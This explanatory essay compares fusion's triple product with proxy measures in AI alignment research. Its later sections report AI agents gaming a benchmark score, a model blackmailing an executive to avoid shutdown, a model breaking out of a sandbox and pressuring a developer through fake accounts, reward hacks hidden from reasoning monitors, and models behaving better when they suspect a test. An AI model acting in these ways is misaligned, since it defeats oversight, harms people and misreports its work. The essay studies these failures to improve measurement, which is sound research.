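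The last gains in the measure are also the most expensive. Lister and Weisen estimate that a small tokamak that reaches 1 keV costs about 5 million euros. ITER's partners budgeted $5 billion in 2006 for a machine that should reach about nine times TFTR's record, and the cost now exceeds $22 billion, according to Live in the Future's *Fusion Power Needs 34 Capacity Doublings to Halve Its Cost*.

Physicists use a logarithmic scale because the values span more than six powers of ten, and a larger machine or a stronger field multiplies the triple product rather than adding a fixed amount. Near ignition, a modest rise in the triple product also produces a large rise in gain, so the short distance left on the chart accurately reflects the physics. But that distance is not a guide to how much money or how many years are still needed.

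### Which breakeven

The remaining distance also depends on how people define success. Holdren works out the shortfall for JET's 69-megajoule shot of 2023, which averaged 11.6 megawatts of fusion power. That was about a third of the heating power, so the shot fell short of scientific breakeven by a factor of three. He estimates that the fusion power could have yielded about 7 megawatts of electricity, while the shot drew 500 megawatts, so it fell short of powering itself by a factor of 70. He leaves out the 35 megawatts of heating power, which also come out of the plasma as heat. Turbines at 40% efficiency would turn the combined heat into about 19 megawatts of electricity, which would reduce that factor to about 27.

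People disagree about whether fusion has already succeeded as science. Dizikes (2026), in *MIT researchers tackle the economic realities of fusion power*, writes that scientists have shown in the past decade that fusion energy works as a physical process. Holdren says that it has yet to reach "scientific feasibility". Dizikes is referring to the 2022 laser shot, which released more energy than the target received, while Holdren compares the output with all the energy the machine consumed.

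The requirements for fusion power have mostly stayed the same. Lawson's minimum gain of 2 was already a requirement for net electricity, and in 1966 the AEC told Congress that the final stage would depend on economics. The ideal ignition temperature is still 4.3 keV. But laboratories and newspapers changed which threshold they celebrated, usually choosing the next one within reach. This explains much of the public's disappointment but little of the delay, because engineers needed to produce cheap electricity all along.

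### Goodhart's law and the hot-ion shots

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. His example was monetary policy, where the link between the money supply and the rest of the economy weakened after governments tried to use it to guide policy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This happens only if people are trying to raise the measure and can do so without improving the result they want.

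Above about 14 keV, raising the temperature increases the triple product more than it helps fusion. TFTR set the tokamak record for the triple product at 43 keV, with a quarter of the gain that JET achieved two years later at 28 keV. But there is only weak evidence that TFTR's physicists were pursuing a high triple product for its own sake. An earlier shot with almost the same central temperature and density produced more than three times the fusion power, so hot ions were also a way to get real fusion from the machine. The record is at most a mild case of a misleading measure, because it makes TFTR look better than JET but would not lead anyone to build the wrong power plant.

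JET's 59-megajoule shot of 2021 is a better candidate for Goodhart's law. It set an energy record at the time, mostly through reactions between beam nuclei and tritium that would contribute little in ITER. But the campaign's main purpose was to practise long pulses with the walls that ITER then planned to use. JET had already given up some performance by installing those walls, the opposite of what Goodhart's law would predict.

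Clear misuse of the triple product, such as substituting the pulse length for the energy confinement time, is easier to find outside the journals. The measure has lasted partly because outsiders could recalculate it from the temperature, density and confinement time, and partly because researchers were willing to stop using it in some cases, as Wurzel and Hsu did for laser shots beyond ignition.

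### A funder's calculation

Suppose a funder thinks the plasma physics has a 20% chance of working. If it works, the funder sees a 10% chance that the wall, the tritium supply, the cost and public acceptance all work out too. The chance of a payoff is 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%. After thirty years of excellent results, the funder raises the first estimate to 90% but has learned nothing about the second, so the chance of a payoff is now 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%.

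The physics has gone from unlikely to nearly certain to work, but the payoff has only gone from very unlikely to unlikely. Making the physics certain would raise the chance of a payoff only to 10%, which is the chance of a payoff if the physics works. If the funder instead learned enough to raise that 10% to 20%, the overall chance would reach 18%.

Success in physics makes the other research more valuable. When the physics stood at 20%, each percentage point added to the second number raised the payoff by a fifth of a point. At 90%, it raises the payoff by nine-tenths of a point. A funder should therefore respond to good plasma results by moving money to materials and manufacturing rather than paying for another plasma record.

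Some evidence would change the second number directly. Engineers could expose wall materials to fusion neutrons until the materials fail, and publish how long they lasted. A test section of wall could breed more tritium than was burned to produce the neutrons striking it. A crew using robots could show whether replacing a radioactive wall takes five weeks or a year. Comparing SPARC's final bill with its budget would also help investors judge how well fusion companies estimate costs. A machine as small as SPARC with a high gain would change both numbers, since a smaller plant should cost less, although more power would pass through each square metre of its wall.

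Money and contracts are weaker evidence. *Fusion is no longer science fiction, but affordable fusion might be* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Google have both agreed to buy fusion electricity. Such a contract shows that a buyer exists at some price, but if the buyer pays only on delivery, it can sign while thinking delivery is unlikely.

A 9% chance may still be worth paying for. If a working industry were worth $100 billion to a country, the rise from 2% to 9% would be worth $7 billion before costs. MIT CEEPR (2025), a policy brief from an energy research centre, argues that Europe risks underinvesting in fusion and that scarce funding makes success less likely. Holdren also supports public research, but he bets against a successful commercial reactor before 2050 and worries that false hopes of quick returns will lock companies into dead ends. The two positions are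 compatible, because fusion can deserve research money even if it doesn't belong in next decade's electricity plans. Lingxi Tang of ETH Zurich takes much the same view in The Straits Times, where he asks governments to treat fusion as development research, "not a 2040 procurement decision".

### Learning rates and the price of solar power

Tang's caution comes from a cost study he published with Noll and Schmidt in *Nature Energy* in 2026. They estimated fusion's experience rate, the percentage by which a technology's cost falls each time its total installed capacity doubles. Because nobody has built a commercial fusion plant, they based the estimate on how unit size, complexity and the need for customisation had affected experience rates in other technologies, and on interviews with fusion experts. Big, complicated plants that engineers must adapt to each site tend to get cheaper slowly.

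Live in the Future reports an estimated range for fusion of 2% to 8%, with a middle value of 5%. Earlier models had assumed 8% to 20%. In IET's *Fusion power may struggle to compete with renewables on cost*, Tang calls the gap between the old assumptions and a sensible range "a large discrepancy".

The number of doublings needed to halve the cost is ln(0.5)/ln(1 − experience rate). The table starts from a single 500-megawatt plant:

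| Experience rate | Doublings to halve the cost | Capacity by then (GW) | Cost left after 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (low estimate for fusion) | 34 | about 10 billion | 82% |
| 5% (middle estimate) | 13.5 | 5,800 | 60% |
| 8% (high estimate) | 8.3 | 160 | 43% |
| 23% (solar panels) | 2.7 | 3 | 7% |

The world's power stations have a total capacity of about 8,500 gigawatts. At a 5% experience rate, fusion would need to supply more than half of that before its cost halved, and at 2% experience would never halve it. These rates are judgements by analogy, and Egemen Kolemen, a physicist at Princeton, objects that analysts made similar forecasts about solar power before its price collapsed. "We haven't built the thing yet, so we don't know," he said. But a tokamak, with a wall that robots must replace, has little in common with small, identical, factory-made solar panels.

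Kolemen's uncertainty applies even more strongly to the starting cost. The same study puts the first plant's capital cost between $1,400 and $43,000 per unit of capacity, a factor of about 30. Even at a learning rate of 8%, it would take about 41 doublings of experience to bring the cost from the top of that range to the bottom. Fusion can prosper with slow learning if the first plants are cheap enough, but if they cost anything like $43,000, even fast learning would take a very long time to make fusion competitive.

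Solar researchers also had a physics measure, efficiency, which is the share of sunlight that a cell turns into electricity. By the late 1990s the best silicon cells in laboratories reached about 25%, against a theoretical limit of about 29%. A chart of efficiency would have made the field look nearly finished while solar electricity was still too expensive for most uses. The industry's best-known chart tracked price instead, which fell by 99% between 1976 and 2023, according to Live in the Future. Price was a better proxy because it is part of the payoff. It reflects every improvement that makes a panel cheaper, in the physics or in the factory, and a customer can compare it with the price of coal power. But it doesn't account for the fact that panels produce nothing at night.

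Fusion researchers could not have measured progress by price, as the solar industry did. Solar companies could sell expensive panels for satellites and remote buildings long before they could compete with power stations, so they had a price to track and sales to learn from. Nobody sells fusion electricity, so the nearest equivalent is an estimated cost for an unbuilt plant, which is much less reliable than a measured triple product.

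### A medical measure that failed outright

Doctors in the 1980s knew that heart-attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. Some drugs suppressed the extra beats, so many doctors prescribed them, expecting to save lives. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sponsored the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to test whether the drugs reduced deaths.

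The researchers first gave each patient a drug and kept only those whose extra heartbeats it suppressed. They then randomly assigned these patients to the drug or a placebo. Over ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The two drugs had suppressed the extra heartbeats but more than doubled the death rate.

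The extra beats were probably more a sign of a damaged heart than the cause of the deaths, and the drugs could themselves trigger fatal rhythms. The triple product is a safer measure in this respect, because it enters the energy balance that keeps a plasma hot. No deuterium–tritium plant can work without enough density, temperature and confinement. ZETA's neutrons in 1957 were more like the extra heartbeats, because neutrons usually accompanied hot fuel but could also come from a few fast nuclei in a cool plasma.

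Researchers in CAST could count deaths within a year, and they stopped giving the two drugs when more patients died on them than on placebo. Nobody can yet compare fusion plants built from high-scoring designs with plants built from low-scoring ones, so a failing proxy in fusion would go undetected for much longer.

### What the triple product got right

The triple product was an accurate measure of progress in the physics. JET's central values in 1997 imply a fuel gain of about 0.6, close to the measured scientific gain of 0.63. Funders who knew the threshold for ignition could also use it to judge announcements like ZETA's, which newspapers celebrated when the machine was more than three million times short of that threshold.

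The measure could also show that some designs were hopeless before anyone paid for a large version, especially once researchers tracked temperature separately. A deuterium–tritium machine that cannot get past 4.3 keV will never ignite, however well it holds its heat. A low score alone is much weaker grounds for rejection. In 1969, T-3 was about 145,000 times short of ignition, yet the tokamak was the right design to back and eventually took the lead. Funders therefore also need an argument about how a design will improve.

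The serious errors came from using the triple product to predict dates. The tokamak record rose mostly when somebody built a larger or stronger machine or added heating to an existing one. Plotting the results by year makes the rise look like a result of time passing. Extending the line to a future date therefore forecasts budgets as much as physics, and after 1995 the next machine took more than thirty years.

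## 2022 to 2026: the intermediate measures that AI alignment research uses

Alignment researchers have no single measure like the triple product. They cannot yet test the future systems that worry them most, so they score existing models, for example on how truthfully they answer trick questions or how often they break out of a test environment. Some of these scores have improved greatly within a year. To judge such a gain, researchers check whether it carries over to something they did not optimise, such as a different task, a larger model or a held-out audit, which tests a model in situations its training did not target.

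### Truthfulness scores and general ability

In the early 2020s, many measures of alignment were sets of questions. TruthfulQA, which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans presented in 2022, has 817 questions that tempt people to repeat a popular mistake, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. It uses the share of true answers as a proxy for honesty. The best model in the original tests answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models tended to do worse because they had learned more of the misconceptions that people write down. TruthfulQA therefore seemed like a good measure of alignment work, since building a bigger model would not raise the score.

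In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues tested whether safety benchmarks were separate from general ability. They ran dozens of language models on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning, and combined each model's results into one capability score, using the weighted average that best separated the models. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, and roughly half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely correlated with capability.

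A more capable model has learned more facts, including which popular beliefs are false, so its truthfulness score rises even if nobody has worked on honesty. Suppose that among existing models, ten extra points of capability usually come with eight extra points on TruthfulQA. If a company releases a model with ten more points of capability and announces a nine-point gain on TruthfulQA, its work on honesty probably contributed about one point. Ren and colleagues call presenting general improvements as safety progress "safetywashing". Some benchmarks did not have this problem. Scores on a test that counts unethical acts in text adventure games did not improve with capability. More capable models did worse on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, since a model that has learned more biology has also learned more dangerous biology.

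A funder who wants to know which alignment project helped learns little from a score that would have risen anyway as models grew. If models do become safer as they grow, that is still good news, and recording it is not a flaw in the measure. TruthfulQA also does not test a case that worries many researchers, in which a model has the correct information but has an incentive to give a different answer.

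In 2025, Ren and another group of colleagues built a test for that case, called MASK. MASK records what a model says it believes, then puts the model under pressure to say otherwise, and counts how often the two answers conflict. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Developers still see this split. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often followed instructions to assert claims it knew to be false.

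### Performance gap recovered

If future AI systems know more than their human supervisors, people will have to train them with feedback that is sometimes wrong. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns, Pavel Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI built a small version of this problem, with a weak model in the role of the human supervisor. They trained the weak model on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples, many of them wrongly. They then trained a much stronger model on those labels. They also trained another copy of the strong model on the correct answers to estimate the best it could do, called the strong ceiling.

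performance gap recovered = (result − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the weak supervisor gets 60% of the answers right, the strong ceiling is 90%, and the strong model trained on the supervisor's flawed labels gets 75%, the score is 15/30, or 0.5. A score of 0 means that the strong model does no better than its supervisor, and a score of 1 means that the supervisor's mistakes did not lower its accuracy.

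Burns and colleagues found that strong models usually outperformed the weaker models whose labels they were trained on. On language tasks, when a very small model supervised one from the GPT-4 family, plain training recovered about 25% of the gap between the small model's performance and that of the large model trained on correct labels. A training rule that let the large model rely more on its own confident answers when they disagreed with the small model's labels raised this to nearly 80%. On predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to practical alignment work, plain training recovered only about 10%.

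The score is a ratio, so it doesn't show the size of the gap. A strong model that goes from 85% to 87.5% when its ceiling is 90% also scores 0.5, although it has gained 2.5 points instead of 15. The score is also noisy when the gap is small. If the supervisor and the ceiling are two points apart, a one-point error in the result moves the score by 0.5.

Calculating the ceiling also requires correct answers, which researchers have in the experiment. People supervising a system that knows more than they do, the situation the score is meant to represent, would not have those answers and could not calculate the score. They would have to trust that a method that worked when a small model taught a larger one would also work for them. Burns and colleagues gave two reasons it might not. A very capable model might easily imitate human errors, while the strong models in the experiment imitated their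 teachers' errors to a lesser extent. Today's models have also read human text on the tasks in question, which may make the right answers easier to bring out than they would be on a task that no human can do.

### Agents that optimised the score

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), AI agents tried to raise this score. The strong model was Qwen 3-4B-Base and the weak teacher was Qwen 1.5-0.5B-Chat, both small models with public weights. Two researchers spent seven days improving four promising methods from earlier work and reached 0.23 on a set of chat tasks. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days. Each could run experiments, share findings on a forum and submit ideas to a server that returned a score. The agents reached 0.97 after about 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of $18,000.

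The agents did better with varied starting points and little guidance. When Anthropic gave them all the same starting point, they settled on similar ideas and reached a little under triple the human score. When it prescribed a fixed workflow, they made much less progress.

Anthropic then tested the two best methods on tasks the agents had not seen. The best one scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, which was still twice the human baseline. The second scored 0.75 in mathematics but lowered performance in coding. Researchers also tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, using the company's production training system, and found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic thinks this may be because the trial was early and used a simple scoring method and only one idea, which is possible. Still, the agents had come within 0.03 of the maximum score on the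 small models before anyone could show a benefit on a model people use.

The agents also tried to raise the score without solving the problem. In mathematics, one found that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. In coding, where the task was to predict whether a program was correct, another ran the program against tests and read off the result. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries. It could do so because people could still follow what the agents had done, and it warns that this may become much harder.

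Later in 2026 Anthropic moved from this stand-in problem to actual faults in models. It had Claude train models to do better on public benchmarks of common alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy, which is the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The score has the same form as the earlier one, with different endpoints:

safety headroom closed = (result − starting score) / (perfect score − starting score)

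A method that raises a benchmark score from 40 to 85 out of 100 closes 45/60, or three-quarters, of the headroom. A perfect score replaces the strong ceiling. This time the best method against deception also worked on a model 4.5 times larger, and the model it trained behaved better in an audit with Petri, a tool that tests models in long conversations. The models also kept their general ability, so the method had not simply taught them to refuse everything. This is the best evidence in the series that optimising a score can produce improvements beyond that score, although the test came from the same company, and a factor of 4.5 is small next to the jump from today's models to much more capable ones.

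### Scores for tools that read a model's insides

Some researchers prefer to study a model's internals rather than its behaviour. Between its layers, a language model represents each piece of text as a list of thousands of numbers. A single concept tends to be spread across many of these numbers, so the list is hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that converts the list into a much longer one in which nearly every entry is zero, then reconstructs the original from it. Researchers hope that each nonzero entry will represent one concept a person can recognise, such as French text or an angry tone.

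They score these tools on sparsity, which is the average number of entries that are not zero, and on reconstruction, which is how accurately the tool rebuilds the original. Fewer active entries make the list easier to read but the reconstruction worse, so a better autoencoder is one that improves the trade-off. A common way to measure reconstruction is to put the rebuilt numbers back into the language model and see how well it still predicts text:

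loss recovered = (error with the layer blanked out − error with rebuilt numbers) / (error with the layer blanked out − normal error)

If the prediction error is 12 with the layer blanked out, 2.2 with the rebuilt numbers and 2.0 normally, the score is 9.8/10, or 98%. The score is this close to 100% only because blanking out a layer ruins the model. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Leo Gao, Tom Dupré la Tour and colleagues rebuilt part of GPT-4's activity with a 16-million-entry autoencoder and scored about 98% on this measure. But the altered GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

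Increasing sparsity can also make an autoencoder's entries less reliable. Suppose that one entry is active for words beginning with E and another for the word "elephant". Both should be active for "elephant", but the autoencoder can use one fewer entry by leaving the first inactive, because the second already implies the letter E. This improves the sparsity score, but anyone who relies on the first entry to find words beginning with E will miss "elephant". Researchers call this feature absorption.

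Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, tested whether better scores meant better tools. They trained more than 200 autoencoders of several designs and compared them on eight measures, including how cleanly they separated concepts and whether they helped with practical tasks such as making a model forget something. Gains on the usual scores did not reliably improve the others. One design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, must rebuild the numbers reasonably well from a small group of entries alone, then from a larger group that contains the first, and so on, which discourages absorption. It did slightly worse than its rivals on sparsity and reconstruction, so a laboratory that chose designs by the usual scores would have rejected it, but it was much better at separating concepts, and its lead grew with the size of the autoencoder.

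In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, by Lewis Smith, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues. The team tested whether sparse autoencoders helped detect harmful intent in users' requests, including disguised requests of kinds absent from the training data. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's internal activations, detected it almost perfectly. Classifiers built on the autoencoder's features did worse, especially on the unfamiliar requests. Training an autoencoder on chat data closed about half the gap. The team decided to give sparse autoencoders lower priority.

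Autoencoders can still be useful despite this result, because they may find concepts that nobody thought to search for, whereas a linear probe needs labelled examples of its target. But researchers worked for years to improve sparsity and reconstruction before they thoroughly checked whether autoencoders beat a simple classifier on a practical task. That comparison takes little work, and they could have made it much earlier.

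### How often a model misbehaves in a test

A more direct measure of alignment is the rate at which a model does something it should not. Researchers build a scenario in which the model could misbehave, run it many times and count how often it does. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch, Benjamin Wright and colleagues gave 16 models access to a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive was about to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options, so the rate shows what a model may do in an extreme situation but does not predict how often models blackmail people in ordinary use.

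Anthropic has since used similar tests to compare successive models. One test measures how often a model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, uses credentials or files from outside it. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Claude Mythos 5.2, as Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. The result also matters to general users because Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as the widely available Fable 5.2, which has stronger safeguards against misuse, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

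Mythos 5's bad score matched its behaviour outside Anthropic's own tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave it a hacking exercise, which was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute left internet access on, as was its practice at the time, and had the model's cybersecurity safeguards disabled. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic and the institute both judged Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested.

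Researchers disagree about why newer models behave better. The cause may be improved training, or newer models may more often recognise a test and behave well because of it, which would make their low rate of bad behaviour in tests a poor guide to their behaviour elsewhere. This effect can be large. In the earlier blackmail study, when researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real, it blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was a test.

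*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic measured its models' suspicion that they were being tested. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of its behavioural audits, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a definite choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic said almost nothing about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

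A rough calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose that a model never misuses outside files when it suspects a test, and does so at some fixed rate *q* when it does not. If it suspects a test in a share *s* of scenarios, then

measured rate = (1 − *s*) × *q*

With *s* at 43% and a measured rate of 3.1%, *q* is about 5.4%. The measurement would then miss less than half of the bad behaviour because of awareness, and most of the fall from 39% would be real. For awareness to explain the whole fall, with *q* still at 39%, the model would have to suspect a test in 92% of scenarios.

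The 43% comes from Anthropic's behavioural audits, not the sandbox test, so it is only a rough guide to *s*. But Opus 5.5 had nearly the same sandbox rate as Mythos 5.2 with a lower awareness score, which suggests that Mythos 5.2's extra awareness had little effect on its rate. Better training probably accounts for much of the fall, but the published numbers are not enough to determine how much.

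Researchers can measure the effect more directly by suppressing the model's internal activity linked to suspecting a test and running the test again. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and saw somewhat more bad behaviour in some cases. The same experiment on the sandbox test would give an estimate of *q* to report beside the 3.1%.

Developers can also count bad behaviour in real use. In its report on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that the unwanted actions it described occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and that they served the user's task rather than a separate goal of the model's. This rate is not comparable with the 3.1% figure, because the sandbox scenarios were built to tempt the model and most real requests give it no reason to misbehave. A rate of 0.01% would still allow up to 10,000 such actions in 100 million completions, and it leaves out any that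 the monitor missed.

Rare behaviour is hard to measure in tests. If a model behaves well in all of *N* independent tests, a researcher can only be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*N*. A thousand clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of 0.3%, and showing a rate below one in a million takes about three million clean runs. All of these runs would also have to resemble real situations.

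### When training reaches the measure

Developers train models to stop the misbehaviour that tests reveal, which creates the conditions for Goodhart's law. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for this training at Anthropic. The experiments used older Claude models and started from the blackmail study and similar fictional dilemmas.

Training the model on cases like those in the test improved its score on the test but not on separate audits, so the training had mostly taught it how to behave in that kind of story. When researchers instead trained it to give good advice to people facing their own ethical dilemmas, its misbehaviour on the fictional test fell to about zero. Training on stories about AI systems that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why.

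If two models both misbehave in 1% of test scenarios, but one trained on similar scenarios and the other only on advice, the second model's score is stronger evidence of good behaviour in general, because that model had to generalize from one kind of situation to another. Readers therefore need to know what the training data contained to interpret a score. Few published scores come with that information, and a developer can often truthfully say that it did not train on the test even if it trained on close imitations of it. To find out how far a training method's effects reach, a developer has to test the model on situations far from the training data, which are also the hardest to choose in advance.

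Google ran into a worse problem when training removed a warning sign without removing the fault. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch reward hacking, in which a model finds a shortcut to a high score without doing the task. If a model writes that it will make the tests pass by editing them, a monitor can flag it. The frequency of such remarks is an easy-to-collect proxy for how often the model cheats, and it works as long as the model writes down what it intends.

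*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Wording related to hacking became 61% less frequent during training, but solutions that showed signs of reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

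The three figures fit together if the marks of hacking track the number of hacks. For every 100 hacks at the start, 11 are silent and 89 are openly discussed. At the end there are 126, of which 46 are silent and 80 are openly discussed. Silent hacks have about quadrupled, while open ones have fallen by only about a tenth, much less than the 61% drop in suspicious wording. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the model was cheating more.

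The run was small and did not produce a released model, so the exact percentages may not hold for larger runs. But in a similar Google run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, which suggests the penalty was the cause. OpenAI researchers had also found in 2025 that coding agents penalised for mentioning cheating in their reasoning learned to cheat without mentioning it. Google uses its own experiment to explain why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

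A model's written reasoning can become uninformative even if training never penalizes what it contains. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what appears in its written reasoning when asked, and that nobody knew this at its release because the test for it did not exist yet. A model with that ability could leave suspicious remarks out of its reasoning without ever being penalized for them. The frequency of such remarks is therefore only as reliable as the measurement of how well the model can hide them, which has to be repeated for every new model.

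## Does alignment need a counterpart to Lawson's criterion?

Lawson derived a threshold for fusion from theory before anyone had built a machine that came near it. His calculation also gave researchers a number for comparing rival designs, including magnetic and inertial confinement. Alignment researchers have many scores but neither such a threshold nor a common scale for ranking rival methods, though they might obtain one without the other.

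### Could theory supply a threshold?

Lawson could calculate a threshold because physicists already knew each term in his energy balance. They knew how readily deuterium and tritium fuse at a given temperature and how much radiation hot electrons give off.

A rough counterpart for an AI system might count serious incidents per year:

serious incidents = *N* × *q* × *m*

*N* is the number of occasions a year on which the model could do serious harm, *q* is the share of those occasions on which it tries, and *m* is the share of attempts that the developer's monitors miss. If there are 100 million occasions, the model tries on one in a million, and the monitors miss 1% of attempts, then the model makes 100 attempts a year and one succeeds. A better value of one factor can make up for a worse value of another, as with density and time in Lawson's formula.

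But *q* and *m* can vary, whereas deuterium and tritium at 14 keV fuse at the same rate everywhere. Every new model has its own *q*, which may change with the situation. The two factors also depend on each other. A model that wanted to do harm and understood its monitors would act only when it expected to get away with it. Then *m* could rise from 1% to nearly 100%, and the number of incidents from one to nearly 100, without warning to a developer who had measured *m* on clumsy attempts.

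Researchers in AI control work on *m* by trying to keep a model from doing damage even if it is hostile. Sam Marks (2025), in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, considers control much easier to score than alignment. For alignment itself, people have not agreed on the quantity to calculate, whereas fusion researchers agree on what energy is even though they have disagreed about which gain to quote. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists two basic obstacles to supervising systems that outperform people. One is choosing a suitable target for alignment, and the other is verifying that a method comes close to it, which is hard because people struggle to judge the systems' work.

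Alignment may never have a usable theory. In the 1980s many researchers treated computer vision as applied mathematics, but the field made its largest advances later, with large image collections, more computing power and shared benchmarks. A researcher who expects alignment to develop the same way has little reason to wait for a theory like Lawson's.

Some developers' thresholds concern ability instead. Under the *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, a developer can consider a model safe from catastrophic risk if it is behind the general frontier of, for example, early 2024, scores well below that frontier's models and human experts on tests of dangerous skills, and has had no special training on chemical or biological data. A model too weak to cause a catastrophe does not have to be aligned to be safe. Today's leading models are far beyond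 that level, so such a threshold gives no guidance about their alignment. Low scores can also mislead, because a model may underperform on purpose. *Safety by Measurement*, a literature review, lists this among the limits of safety evaluations, along with the difficulty of proving that a capability is absent.

### One scale for rival methods

A common scale looks more attainable. Marks, who works on alignment at Anthropic, points out that researchers in other parts of machine learning know what they are trying to improve. Architecture designers, for example, try to reduce a model's error in predicting text for a given amount of computing. Alignment researchers have no such number, so they argue about whether interpretability or some other approach is working, and the field follows the opinions of a few senior people.

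He proposes a number for alignment auditing, which means investigating a model for hidden goals and bad habits. Researchers plant a fault in a model and have an AI agent search for it many times, first without an extra tool and then with it. If the agent finds the fault in 40 of 100 runs without the tool and 55 of 100 with it, the tool adds 15 percentage points to the success rate. The same test works for a tool that reads the model's internal activity and for one that searches its training data.

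Marks says he had only one high-quality test case for open-ended audits, a model with a planted goal that took an estimated 8 to 12 person-months to build. He also worries that if researchers rely on planted faults, they could develop tools that work only on those. He suggests adding faults that users discovered after a model's release, such as the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o.

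A commenter on his post expected most tools to score near 0% or near 100% on any given fault, which is a problem for an average score. Suppose one tool finds every hidden goal and no flattery, and another does the reverse. Each averages 50%, as does a tool that finds half of each, so the averages would not reveal that the first two together would find every fault of both kinds. The triple product can combine density and confinement time in one number because a higher value of one can make up for a lower value of the other. Auditing tools may not be interchangeable in that way.

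Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objected to the whole approach. He argued that great science comes from new ways of describing the world, which people cannot score against the old ones, and that bad metrics are worse than none because they mislead people. Marks agreed about bad metrics but said critics should judge the particular metric he was proposing on its merits. He added that solving a problem nobody else can solve is good evidence of an insight, as physicists showed in 1945 with the atomic bomb.

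Fusion gives each of them some support. Lawson's threshold rested on nuclear physics that nobody had discovered by trying to raise a score. But the formulas that predict a tokamak's energy confinement time are fits to measurements, and engineers used them to design ITER when physicists still could not calculate the turbulence.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda and colleagues (2025) argue for measures of progress, partly because of a mistake they made. Their Google DeepMind team, which has given sparse autoencoders lower priority, now thinks it would have learned much faster by testing them on practical tasks sooner. They advise researchers to choose a "North Star", a meaningful step towards making advanced AI go well, and then a proxy task that tracks it. They consider a proxy task good if success on it would convince the researchers that they had made progress towards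 the North Star.

Commenting on the post by Nanda and colleagues, Ngo complained that much of the field no longer even aspires to solve misalignment. A commenter replied that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from small steps. Part of their disagreement is about whether partial success is valuable. If halving the risk of a catastrophe is worthwhile, a measure that shows small improvements is useful. Someone who thinks that only a deep theory of intelligence will prevent disaster may see those improvements as a distraction.

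### Rehearsing supervision

Some measures use present-day systems to study a future problem. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) did this for scalable oversight, the supervision of systems that may know more than their supervisors. They used a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers pick a task on which a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work from the model without expert help, and the experts judge the result at the end.

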